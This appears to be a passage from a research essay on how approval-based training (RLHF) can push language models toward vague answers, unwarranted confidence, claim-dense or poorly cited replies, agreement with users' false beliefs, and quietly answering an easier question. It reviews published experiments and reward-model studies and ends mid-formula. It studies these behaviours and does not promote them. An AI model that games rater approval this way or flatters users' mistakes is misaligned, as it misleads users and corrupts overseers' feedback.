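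### When vagueness pays

Vague answers are nearly always true, so there are hardly any false ones to compare them with. To measure their truth advantage, a researcher has to check whether the model's best guess was right. A model whose best guess is that the bridge will open in May and one whose best guess is October can both write the vague sentence in the table. Raters will approve of it equally often whether the guess behind it was right or wrong.

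Whether training favours the vague sentence depends on how it compares with a precise guess. By the earlier formula for mean approval, a precise guess wins approval at the rate s · (1 − (1 − a) · c), where a is the model's chance of being right, c the rater's chance of finding an error, and s the approval rate when the rater finds none. Suppose raters never find an error in a vague answer but approve it less often because it is less useful, at the rate s · (1 − d). Training favours vagueness when

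(1 − a) · c > d

A vague answer earns more approval than a precise guess when the chance that the guess is wrong and the rater notices is greater than the amount by which raters mark down vagueness. If the model is wrong 40% of the time and raters catch half of its errors, that chance is 20%. The vague answer then earns more approval if raters mark it down by 10%, but not if they mark it down by 30%. If raters catch only 5% of the errors, the chance falls to 2%, and even a slight dislike of vague answers makes guessing the better choice.

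Training on human approval rewards vague answers when raters notice errors in more specific ones. If raters can't tell a right date from a wrong one, leaving the date out does little to improve the model's ratings.

The most direct evidence on vagueness comes from reward models. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o write a vague answer and a specific answer of similar length to each of 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing. Four open reward models chose the vague answer about 61% of the time on average, much more often than human judges did, and disagreed with the judges' majority verdict on more than half of the pairs. The researchers did the judging themselves because the questions required expertise, and ordinary raters may care less about specifics.

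Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalized vague statements less in the training data because such statements are harder to falsify. They did not test this explanation, and the reward models may instead have scored vague answers higher because those answers looked complete. The researchers defined vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones, so the vague answers also covered more topics. One mentioned data, methods, evaluation, applications and future challenges without explaining any of them.

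### The objection that raters want a firm answer

DeVilling's philosophical essay *The Polite Liar* argues that RLHF pushes models toward confidence. In DeVilling's view, raters prefer answers that sound helpful and complete and mark down "I don't know", so a model learns to make assertions whether or not it has grounds for them. The essay reports no new experiments and relies on earlier studies and a few transcripts, such as one in which a model gave the exact time in Tokyo without access to a clock. Its claim that RLHF gives truth no weight goes too far, since raters who catch errors do reward truth. Several experiments are relevant to its more specific claim that raters dislike uncertainty.

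#### What preference data and reward models favour

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study of models available in 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and uncertainty, such as "maybe". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters thus seemed to penalize hedges without rewarding expressions of certainty. However, the differences are small, and one dataset was synthetic. The comparison also did not rule out that answers with hedges were worse in other ways.

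A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger bias. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. If differences between scores are log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means the model would prefer a plain statement to an uncertain one more than 99% of the time. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight preference in its data. But Zhou and colleagues scored only the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", whereas reward models normally judge full answers.

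Zhou and colleagues also found that a model can seem certain without saying that it is. They showed 25 people the opening words of an AI's answers to questions about obscure capital cities and asked whether they would rely on each answer. People said they would rely on nearly 90% of the answers whether they began plainly or with an expression of certainty, but only about 10% of those that began with an expression of uncertainty. A model can therefore gain most of the benefit of sounding confident by leaving out its hedges.

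To isolate the effect of confidence, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the original dataset marked the answer as rejected. In two model families, models also reported high confidence much more uniformly after preference training than before it.

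Preference datasets rarely include numerical confidence scores, so the reward models may have extrapolated from other features of the data. Raters might not share the bias, but the reward still affects what the policy learns. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Policies trained with it were better calibrated than those from standard RLHF and about as accurate or more so. So at least part of the overconfidence came from how the reward treated confidence, and overconfidence is not an inevitable result of RLHF.

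The bias has persisted in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had examined and others near the top of a current leaderboard. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When X was wrong, all five significantly favoured the direct statement. When only the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. A model trained on such scores would lose reward by hedging even when its answer was wrong, which is when a hedge helps the user most.

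#### What people make of hedges

People's reactions to hedges are more mixed. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises two experiments on advice from language models. In the first, by Kim and colleagues (2024), first-person hedges made users less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it, but made the users' own answers more accurate. Hedges without "I" had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act. Users judged the model to be equally honest and competent with or without hedges. In the second experiment, by Xu and colleagues (2025, unrelated to *The Policy Cliff*), players of a word game were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that contained hedges or extra assurances.

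In both experiments, the hedges appeared regardless of whether the advice was right, so users could not have learned to value them as a warning. People also differ in how much they like to hear about uncertainty. In a science-news experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke (2023), described in *Why Bother Me Again?*, disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect on readers but raised trust in the scientists among those who said they liked to hear about it.

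*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes close to measuring the truth advantage of different wordings. Participants read messages from a worker who had followed instructions to place puzzle pieces, and rated whether the placement was correct. The table shows how much higher they rated correct placements than wrong ones.

| What participants saw | Rating gap between correct and wrong placements |
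|---|---|
| Generic message | −0.1 |
| More detailed message | 16.8 |
| Hedged message | 27.7 |
| The puzzle board itself | 26.6 |

Hedged messages helped people judge the placements about as well as seeing the board did. But detailed and hedged messages also made people rate the work as less likely to be correct, which was reasonable because only 36% of the placements were right. If raters reward work that seems correct, training would favour the generic messages, which did not help people tell correct placements from incorrect ones. That would satisfy premises 1 and 3 in a single task, though the study measured perceived correctness, not preference between answers.

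The benefit of hedging also depends on when it is used. In an exploratory part of the study, messages included a hedge only when a measure of uncertainty passed a threshold, and the gap fell to 8.8.

Together, the reward-model studies suggest that raters' dislike of uncertainty may not protect against vagueness, because an answer can be vague without admitting doubt. "Bridge openings depend on inspections, weather and funding" sounds assured but doesn't tell the user when the bridge will open. Reward models that give low scores to "I'm not sure" and high scores to broad overviews would favour such a sentence on both counts. Nobody has tested this combination by training a model on it, but it would explain how firm claims and evasive wording could become more common at the same time.

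### More facts and more errors

A model can also win people over by giving them more information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant in the treatment groups talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

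The researchers also counted 466,769 factual claims in the conversations and used a language model with web search to rate their accuracy. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but several methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on opinion | Factual claims | Accurate claims |
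|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 → 10.6 points, across models | Under 10 → over 25 per conversation, for the March 2025 GPT-4o | 78% → 62%, for the March 2025 GPT-4o |
| Picking the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most, in open models | 2.3 points more | 1.15 more | 2.2 points fewer |
| Combining the most persuasive settings, compared with the average condition | 9.4 → 15.9 points | 5.6 → 22.5 per conversation | 84% → 70% |

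Across the eight persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point change in opinion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had trained for conversation. Telling the model to use information made it more persuasive than telling it to use storytelling or appeal to the listener's moral values.

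The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, which made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Persuasion also did not rise with the number of false claims once they accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 supporting facts may run out of true ones.

Persuasion and accuracy do not always conflict. Among models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Fine-tuning on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without significantly changing persuasion. But a newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one and 12.5 points less accurate. The researchers couldn't identify the cause because they couldn't see how OpenAI had changed the model's training.

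None of these methods rewarded approval. The reward model predicted how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. The system used those predictions to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, not for reinforcement learning. The results show what selection for persuasion favours, and they apply to RLHF only if raters also prefer answers with more facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that quantity matters. AI systems outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers, but coached experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and message length. In *Just the Facts*, however, roughly halving the length of a model's replies did not substantially weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories. A few relevant facts may be enough when they address the listener's own reasons.

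#### Why a long list of facts is hard to check

A person could look up most of these claims individually, but not 22 of them during a nine-minute conversation. Suppose an answer contains one false claim and a rater has time to check two claims, chosen at random. If the answer makes 5 claims, the rater has a 40% chance of checking the false one. If it makes 25, the chance is 8%. The truth advantage is proportional to the chance of finding the error, so it also falls by four-fifths, even though each claim is as easy to check as before.

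A rater who checks only a few claims is less likely to catch a false one when it is surrounded by many true ones. Adding more false claims does not hide errors in this way. If 30% of an answer's claims are false, checking two at random will find at least one error about half of the time, however long the answer is. A rater who rejects any answer with an error would discourage such an answer, while one who subtracts a little for each error found might still prefer it to a shorter one.

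Extra words and extra claims have different effects. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen answers without changing anything else, people preferred the longer version only 34% of the time, while reward models scored it higher 60% of the time. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalize wordiness so heavily that they sometimes score a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. This penalty discourages padding, but a model could avoid it by fitting more claims into fewer words.

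### Citations that few readers open

People may take citations as a reason to skip checking a detailed answer, even though citations should make it easier to check. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing two answers to their own questions, written by models that could search the web. Answers with more citations won more often. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a lead of one unit on the researchers' normalised measure raises an even chance of winning to about 55%. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334.

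For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as strongly as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant pages were on a related topic. In other cases the answer went slightly beyond what the page stated, which a reader would notice only by comparing the answer with the page.

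Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been more thorough, and voters may have rewarded the thoroughness. An experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers would test whether voters reward the citations themselves.

A small study suggests that voters might miss the difference because they rarely check references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references in every system, yet mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated a public service that answered questions about the EU before a referendum.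 Its expert reviewers, by contrast, flagged a source in more than a third of the web-search answers they examined, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. Raters whose job is to check sources would presumably give irrelevant citations much less credit.

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found that naming sources increased trust more than any other kind of explanation they tested, but only for factual or technical questions. On subjective questions, people largely ignored the sources.

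### Which direction to expect

Models should become vaguer when raters look hard for errors but give little credit for specifics. Instructing raters to count false statements would create these conditions, because a vague answer contains almost none. The effect should be strongest on questions the model often gets wrong. This prediction rests mainly on the inequality above, since the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues can't separate vagueness from the appearance of completeness.

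Confident, precise answers should become more common where raters want a single answer and can't easily check it, as when they vote quickly on an obscure fact. This shift has the strongest evidence of the three, at least for reward models, which scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged ones in tests from 2024 to 2026. A developer who trains a model with such a reward model should expect fewer hedges, even if the company's own raters don't mind them.

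Training on human approval should make answers denser with detail on open-ended questions, where raters can check only a few claims and treat the amount of evidence as a sign of quality. In *Search Arena*, the preference for longer answers was about half as strong on simple factual questions as across all questions. Training would reward extra detail less if raters knew which claim the conclusion depends on and checked it first.

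For approval to reward calibrated hedges, raters need to learn whether the answers were right. Zhou and colleagues gave people this feedback in a trivia game, where they gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. The AI expressed certainty only when it was right and uncertainty only when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Raters who never see the outcome lack the players' reason to value hedges. However, the game measured reliance rather than approval, and raters could still mark down a hedged answer they found useful.

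A single answer can also combine detail, hedging and vagueness. Asked when the bridge will open, a model could give its length, its cost, the name of the contractor and the date of the last inspection, with a citation for each, and then conclude that it "could open in the coming months". A rater who checked these facts would find them all correct, but only the vague conclusion addresses the opening date. To detect a shift toward such answers, researchers would have to classify the part that answers the question separately from the rest.

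## Questions on which raters already hold strong beliefs

On some questions, raters have made up their minds before they read the answer. Jones and colleagues found that truth had its largest persuasive advantage among confident listeners, mainly because those who were right were hard to mislead. But a rater can be just as confident in a false belief, and will then tend to mark down the true answer.

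### Right, wrong, unsure or committed

A rater's prior is what they believed about the question, and how confidently, before reading the answer. To see how the prior affects the truth advantage, suppose raters score an answer by how likely they think it is to be true after reading it. Suppose also that true answers have slightly better arguments, so reading a true answer triples the odds the rater gives its claim, while reading a false one doubles them. With these invented numbers, the truth advantage depends almost entirely on the prior.

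| Rater before reading | Approval of the true answer | Approval of the false answer | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of the true answer | 96% | 18% | 78 points |
| Unsure | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| 90% sure of the false answer | 25% | 95% | −70 points |

A rater who is 90% sure of the true answer gives it odds of 9 to 1. Reading a response that gives the true answer raises those odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. The false answer starts at odds of 1 to 9, and reading a response that gives it raises them only to 2 to 9, or 18%.

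True answers have the same advantage in argument in all three rows. A rater's strong prior belief doesn't change that advantage, but it adds a much larger one to whichever answer the rater already believes. This helps the true answer if the rater is right, but makes the false answer more persuasive overall if the rater is wrong.

When confident raters disagree, the average truth advantage depends on what share of them are right. In this example, it stays positive as long as more than about 47% are right. The danger is therefore greatest on questions where a misconception is common. Hiring more raters from the same population wouldn't help on those questions, because it would only measure their mistaken preference more precisely.

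Some raters hold strong views on questions with no agreed answer, such as whether a country should abolish its monarchy. The verdict then has no truth advantage, although the facts offered in support of it can still be true or false. Answers that agree with the rater still have an advantage. If every argument doubles the odds of its conclusion, a committed rater gives 95% approval to an answer on their own side and 18% to one on the other side.

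On such a question, the answer that training favours depends on whether the model can tell what the rater thinks. If raters are evenly split and the prompt gives no hint, taking either side gets an average rating of about 56%, so a noncommittal answer that everyone rates at 65% does better. If users state their views and raters share them, agreeing gets 95%. The same training could thus make a model agreeable with users who state their views and evasive with those who don't. The results of Liang and colleagues show a faint sign of evasiveness, since weasel words increased more than any other label on the political test set, though the training had probably covered only shopping.

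### One advisor or two

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people with strong views about COVID-19, a subject where the facts can be checked. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less effectively than surgical masks.

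Each judge first marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then had three rounds of conversation with one or two GPT-4o advisors that had access to reference sources. A single advisor argued for a randomly assigned side, while two advisors argued for opposite sides. Afterwards, the judge gave a final verdict, a new confidence rating and a written reason. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average.

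| Judges | Accuracy with one advisor (before → after) | Accuracy with two advisors (before → after) | Lead of two advisors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream beliefs | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical beliefs | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points |

Debate between two advisors made both groups more accurate. A single advisor made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptical judges somewhat more accurate. Among skeptical judges, the 4.7-point lead of two advisors over one was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), although the paper's abstract presents it as a benefit of debate. A test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was also inconclusive (p = 0.13). The experiment is therefore better evidence that a second advisor helps overall than that it helps one group more.

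The first version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested climate claims only with AI judges. The published version also had people judge them, and its abstract reports a 4–10% lead for debate across the two subjects.

Mainstream judges were only slightly more accurate than skeptical judges before hearing any advice, getting about 64% of claims right compared with about 61%. Rahman and colleagues point out that someone who correctly believes that masks work can still misjudge a specific claim about cloth masks. A judge's first verdict on a claim is therefore a better guide to whether their prior was right than their general outlook is.

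### Agreement as a form of answer

Rahman and colleagues report how often judges' final verdicts were correct, split by whether the single advisor was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first verdict. These figures also show how often the final verdicts sided with the advisor.

| Single advisor's position | Judge sided with it when it was right | Judge sided with it when it was wrong | Truth advantage | Overall |
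|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judge's first verdict | 89.6% | 81.1% | 8.5 points | 86.2% |
| Disagreed with the judge's first verdict | 74.7% | 50.7% | 24.0 points | 59.6% |

Judges who started out right heard either a true argument that agreed with them or a false one that disagreed. They sided with the advisor 89.6% of the time when the argument was true and 50.7% when it was false, a truth advantage of 39 points. For judges who started out wrong, the false argument was the one that agreed with them, and the truth advantage was −6 points. Prior beliefs therefore had the expected effect in both directions, but the reversal was small and could easily be due to chance. Three-quarters of the judges who started out wrong accepted a true argument against their own verdict, so they were far more open to correction than the rater in the invented example.

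If agreement counts as a form of answer, this table resembles the invented table for checkable and unverifiable answers. Agreeing advice persuaded judges more often than disagreeing advice, and its success depended less on whether it was true, as premises 1 and 3 of the argument for drift require. The difference in overall success is far too large to be chance. The difference in truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance in a rough calculation that treats every session as independent.

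Mainstream judges sided with an advisor who agreed with them almost as often when the advisor was wrong (90.7%) as when it was right (91.2%). Skeptical judges did so 72.3% of the time when the advisor was wrong and 88.1% when it was right.

Advice that agreed with judges' first verdicts succeeded in large part because judges kept those verdicts, so the table doesn't show that agreement makes an argument more persuasive. This distinction matters little for approval training, because a rater who marks an answer as right because they already believed it gives the model the same reward as a rater whom the answer convinced.

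#### When confidence protects mistakes

Jones and colleagues found that confidence protected correct answers much more than wrong ones. When a single advisor argued about COVID-19, confidence protected both about equally.

| Judge's initial confidence | Right verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 40.7% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 35.6% | 46.5% |
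| Strong (70–100) | 26.7% | 41.9% |

One possible reason is that confidence about COVID-19 comes partly from allegiance, which doesn't help anyone find the flaw in a false argument. Someone who is confident about a logic puzzle is more likely to have worked out the answer. However, the percentages include sessions in which the advisor agreed with the judge, so they only roughly measure resistance to an opposing argument.

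Judges who heard one advisor also became badly calibrated. Their final confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.335 (lower is better), compared with 0.231 after a debate. Answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after hearing one advisor.

### What single answers would reward

RLHF has no built-in opponent to argue against a false answer, so the results with one advisor are the closer comparison. They suggest that raters with strong views would often reward an answer for matching what they already believed. But the comparison is loose, because the judges questioned an advisor for three rounds as it defended its side, while a rater usually reads an answer once.

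*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about AI judges, separates these two situations. In one format, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer, which the post describes as the closest equivalent of a language model labelling answers for training. In another, the model that proposed the answer goes on defending it. In a later version, which covers code, logic and mathematics, the continued defence led less capable models to accept wrong answers much more often. If people react similarly, the experiment with one advisor may overstate how often raters accept a false answer that they read only once.

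However, a model that has gone through many rounds of approval training might mislead raters more often than these advisors did. The advisors were ordinary copies of GPT-4o instructed to argue a side, and nobody had trained them to persuade these judges. Khan and colleagues found that judges with a single advisor were less accurate when the advisor was more persuasive.

Comparing two answers can bring back some of the benefit of debate, provided the answers disagree. The later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* found that, with more capable models, one opening speech from a critic helped the judge about as much as a full debate. A rater who compares an answer endorsing a false belief with one correcting it is in a similar position, though neither answer was written to rebut the other.

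Pairs in which one answer endorses the user's belief and the other corrects it become rarer as a model becomes more agreeable. If half of the model's answers endorse the belief, half of all randomly drawn pairs are mixed in this way. If 90% do, only 18% of the pairs are mixed, and in the rest the rater cannot choose between agreement and correction.

Developers could also ask a language model to judge the answers. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same claims and conversations that people had judged. After hearing one advisor, it reached the same verdict as the human judge only 52.2% of the time, which is about chance level. Agreement rose to 64.7% when they gave the model a persona with the judge's demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. Replacing human raters with a model could therefore change which beliefs the training rewards.

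AI judges with personas were also more accurate than the people they imitated. After a debate in which the debaters knew the persona, the judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Taking on a person's beliefs didn't make the model repeat that person's mistakes, so these judges may be a poor way to study how biased raters would respond.

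### How raters' beliefs enter the reward model

The judges in this experiment favoured claims that matched their own beliefs. A model in training usually has no information about the rater, but the prompt often shows what the user believes, because the user states the belief or asks a question that assumes it. Sycophancy arises when raters reward answers for agreeing with a user's false belief.

Sharma and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, raters were more likely to prefer answers that better matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. This was an association in existing data, and it did not show how such a preference would affect a reward model and the policy trained on it.

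To answer that question, Shapira and colleagues consider a prompt that contains a false belief and look only at mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. Let P be the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer in such a pair. Their measure of rater bias is the average log-odds of that preference:

B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

A value of zero means that raters favour neither side on this scale, and a positive value means they favour agreement. Only pairs with one endorsing and one correcting answer count, because comparing two answers of the same kind can't show which kind raters prefer.

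By Theorem 4, if the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives endorsing answers a higher average score exactly when B is positive. The proof also shows that the gap between the two average scores equals B. With enough data, the reward model reproduces the raters' bias unchanged.

The invented raters from the first table show how prior beliefs affect the reward. When they compare the two answers directly, a rater who is 90% sure of the false belief picks the endorsing answer 86% of the time, and one who is 90% sure of the truth picks it 7% of the time. If 60% of raters hold the false belief, the endorsing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, so B is about 0.17. Training can amplify this slight preference. If every endorsing answer scores 0.17 more than every correcting one, the reweighting formula raises the share of endorsing answers from 30% to about 50% at β =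 5.

A few very convincing corrections can outweigh a widespread preference for agreement. Suppose answers that endorse a mistake win 60% of their comparisons with nine out of ten corrections, but only 1% with the tenth, which explains the mistake unusually clearly. The endorsing answers still win 54% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections the higher average score. The reward for correcting people depends on both how many raters share the mistake and how good the best corrections are.

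#### When preferences don't fit the model

Real preferences rarely fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, so Theorem 5 allows for error. Let ε be the average difference between the real and predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

average score of endorsing answers − average score of correcting answers ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If B exceeds the last term, the reward model is certain to favour agreement on average. Suppose the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%. If the predictions are off by one percentage point on average, the last term is 0.11, so the bias of 0.17 in the example is large enough. If they are off by two points, the term is 0.22, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the reward model favours agreement, although it may still do so. The result is therefore most useful when raters have a strong bias, since it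 is inconclusive when their bias is slight.

### When users rate answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may prefer the answer that seems kinder to the user, or may hold the same false belief as the user and reward the answer for matching it. The COVID-19 experiment bears on the second explanation, which they call self-agreement.

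The effect of changing who rates the answers should depend on which of the two explanations matters more. A rater who also asked the question always shares the user's misconception, while an independent rater shares it only some of the time. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from others. If kindness is the main cause, changing the raters should make less difference. The researchers did not test the conjecture, but a developer could by collecting both kinds of ratings for the same answers.

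The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 fits the conjecture, because it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Such ratings should favour agreement because they normally come from the person who asked the question, and that person usually rates an answer without seeing a competing one that might expose a mistake.

Still, the episode can't show which condition mattered, or whether self-agreement did. OpenAI changed more than one part of the training, and people may give a thumbs-up to praise or reassurance that doesn't involve any factual belief. Much of the behaviour users noticed was flattery of that kind, which these theorems' definition of sycophancy doesn't cover.

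### What the reward models favoured

The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreement with the user's mistake on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The questions came from SycophancyEval, a test set Sharma and colleagues built from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer than when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. It was similar across source benchmarks and reward model architectures, so the preference does not seem specific to one dataset or model.

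The reward models scored answers from a model that was instructed to agree or disagree, and it may have done one more gracefully than the other. A correction might get a low score just because it is awkwardly written. A second experiment partly addresses this concern by using answers that a model wrote without such instructions.

For that experiment, Shapira and colleagues divided the prompts into those where the reward model had favoured agreement and those where it had favoured correction. They then applied best-of-N selection to answers from an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the first group and less sycophantic on the second.

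Some of this result was inevitable, since picking answers with a reward model that prefers agreement tends to produce more agreement. But the researchers had measured the preference as an average over answers from a different model, while best-of-N selection depends on the few highest scores. The average still predicted the direction of the change. A developer could therefore use this kind of measurement, which takes fairly little compute, to find the prompts on which further optimization is likely to make a model more sycophantic.

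The paper also compares the instruction-tuned model with a version further trained by reinforcement learning. The further-trained version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts, even though the reward models favoured correction on most of them. One possible explanation is that the original model already corrected the user nearly every time on prompts where correction scored higher, so training could hardly improve it there but could still make it worse on the others. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and comparing a single pair of models can't rule out that some other part of the training caused the difference.

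### When the user is right

Users' beliefs are often true, and when they are, agreeing with them is correct. Rewarding agreement could even make a model more accurate if its users know more than it does. On this view, a finding that raters prefer agreement is not evidence of a problem until someone shows that those beliefs are false.

Shapira and colleagues build this condition into their definition of sycophancy, which they measure only on prompts that convey a false belief, as the average share of answers that endorse it. They also exclude mistakes that a model makes without any hint from the user. If a model names the wrong capital city when asked neutrally, it lacks knowledge. It would be sycophantic only if it changed its answer after the user suggested a wrong one.

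The COVID-19 data show why false beliefs need separate attention. Judges were initially right in 61% of the sessions with one advisor. Based on how they responded in the experiment, they would have sided with an advisor that always told the truth in 84% of their final verdicts, and with one that always agreed with them in 86%. The totals are close because both advisors would have said the same thing whenever the judge was initially right. The whole difference comes from the other 39% of sessions, where the agreeing advisor would have endorsed the judge's mistake.

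A model that often agrees with users can also look accurate while adding nothing to what they already know. Suppose users are right about 80% of a set of two-option questions. A model that always agrees with them is right 80% of the time too, but it never exposes their mistakes. A model that is right only 75% of the time, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, disagrees with them on 35% of the questions, including three-quarters of the ones they got wrong. Users who looked up the disputed questions could correct those mistakes.

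The objection still applies to how researchers test for the problem. A model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score on prompts with false beliefs but be useless. Researchers therefore need to include matching prompts in which the user's belief is true, and check that the model still agrees with them. The conclusion also assumes that the model can answer correctly on its own. When it can't, and the user has good reason to be confident, deferring to the user is sensible, and a rater who rewards it is not making a mistake.

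## How a model can choose what it is judged on

Premise 2, that the policy can move between questions and answer forms, is harder to defend for questions because the developer usually supplies the prompts. But a rater's approval doesn't always depend on the answer to the question in the prompt. Suppose a tenant asks, "Was my landlord right to keep my deposit?" A rater with enough time could check a legal answer against the contract and local law. The table shows five ways a model can earn approval for something other than the legal answer.

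| Route | What the model does | What training has to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an ambiguous prompt the easier way | Takes "right" to mean fair, not lawful | Single answers |
| Answering a nearby question | Explains how deposit disputes usually go | Single answers |
| Choosing a side | Argues for the tenant, who will probably agree | Single answers, with some clue to what the rater believes |
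| Steering later turns | Gets the tenant talking about the landlord's motives | Whole conversations, or single replies that happen to have this effect |
| Drawing certain users | Attracts people who want sympathy, whose prompts then enter the training data | Repeated rounds of data collection |

### Changing the question within one answer

Training can make a model more likely to take "right" to mean "fair" if that reading earns more approval, just as it can make answers vaguer. The reading seems likely to earn more approval here, because the tenant probably has a firm view about fairness and little legal knowledge. Training can likewise favor an accurate account of how deposit disputes usually go, if that earns more approval. Raters who compare such a reply with one that addresses the law may notice the evasion, but only if the model still produces both.

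A model could also ask what the tenant means. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports that language models ask for clarification less often than people do and tend to answer one interpretation instead. *STaR-GATE* (2024) notes that preference training optimizes single replies, and that earlier research found such training can reduce a model's ability to ask follow-up questions.

Rating replies one at a time can train a model to guess when it should ask. In the test setting of *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a model has to identify the object a user means, and each question lowers its score by 0.1. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, a question that would identify the object is worth asking whenever a guess has less than a 90% chance of being right. But raters who see only one reply give the question no credit for the better answer that would follow. If they approve of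 40% of clarifying questions and 50% of guesses, training favours guessing.

Preference training can also teach a model not to commit to one reading. In *It Depends* (2025), a model attempted a single answer to 92% of test questions with an ambiguous reference. After preference training aimed at this problem, its share of correct responses rose from 13% to 96%, and many of these were hedges or requests for clarification. The two studies show that models often commit to one reading and that this depends on what training rewards, but they don't show that models pick the reading on which approval is easiest to win.

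Some prompts, such as a request for a story, leave the topic entirely to the model, so training could make popular topics more common even if the prompts stay the same. A narrow range of topics in a trained model would be weak evidence of this. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, re-examined reports that some models had become unusually certain of their outputs. The effect did not reproduce in an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and it was stronger in one trained only on sample answers.

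### Avoiding a verdict

A model can raise its average approval by declining tasks on which it would probably fail. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, deliberately trained this behaviour into a model that suggests edits as programmers type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is

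0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

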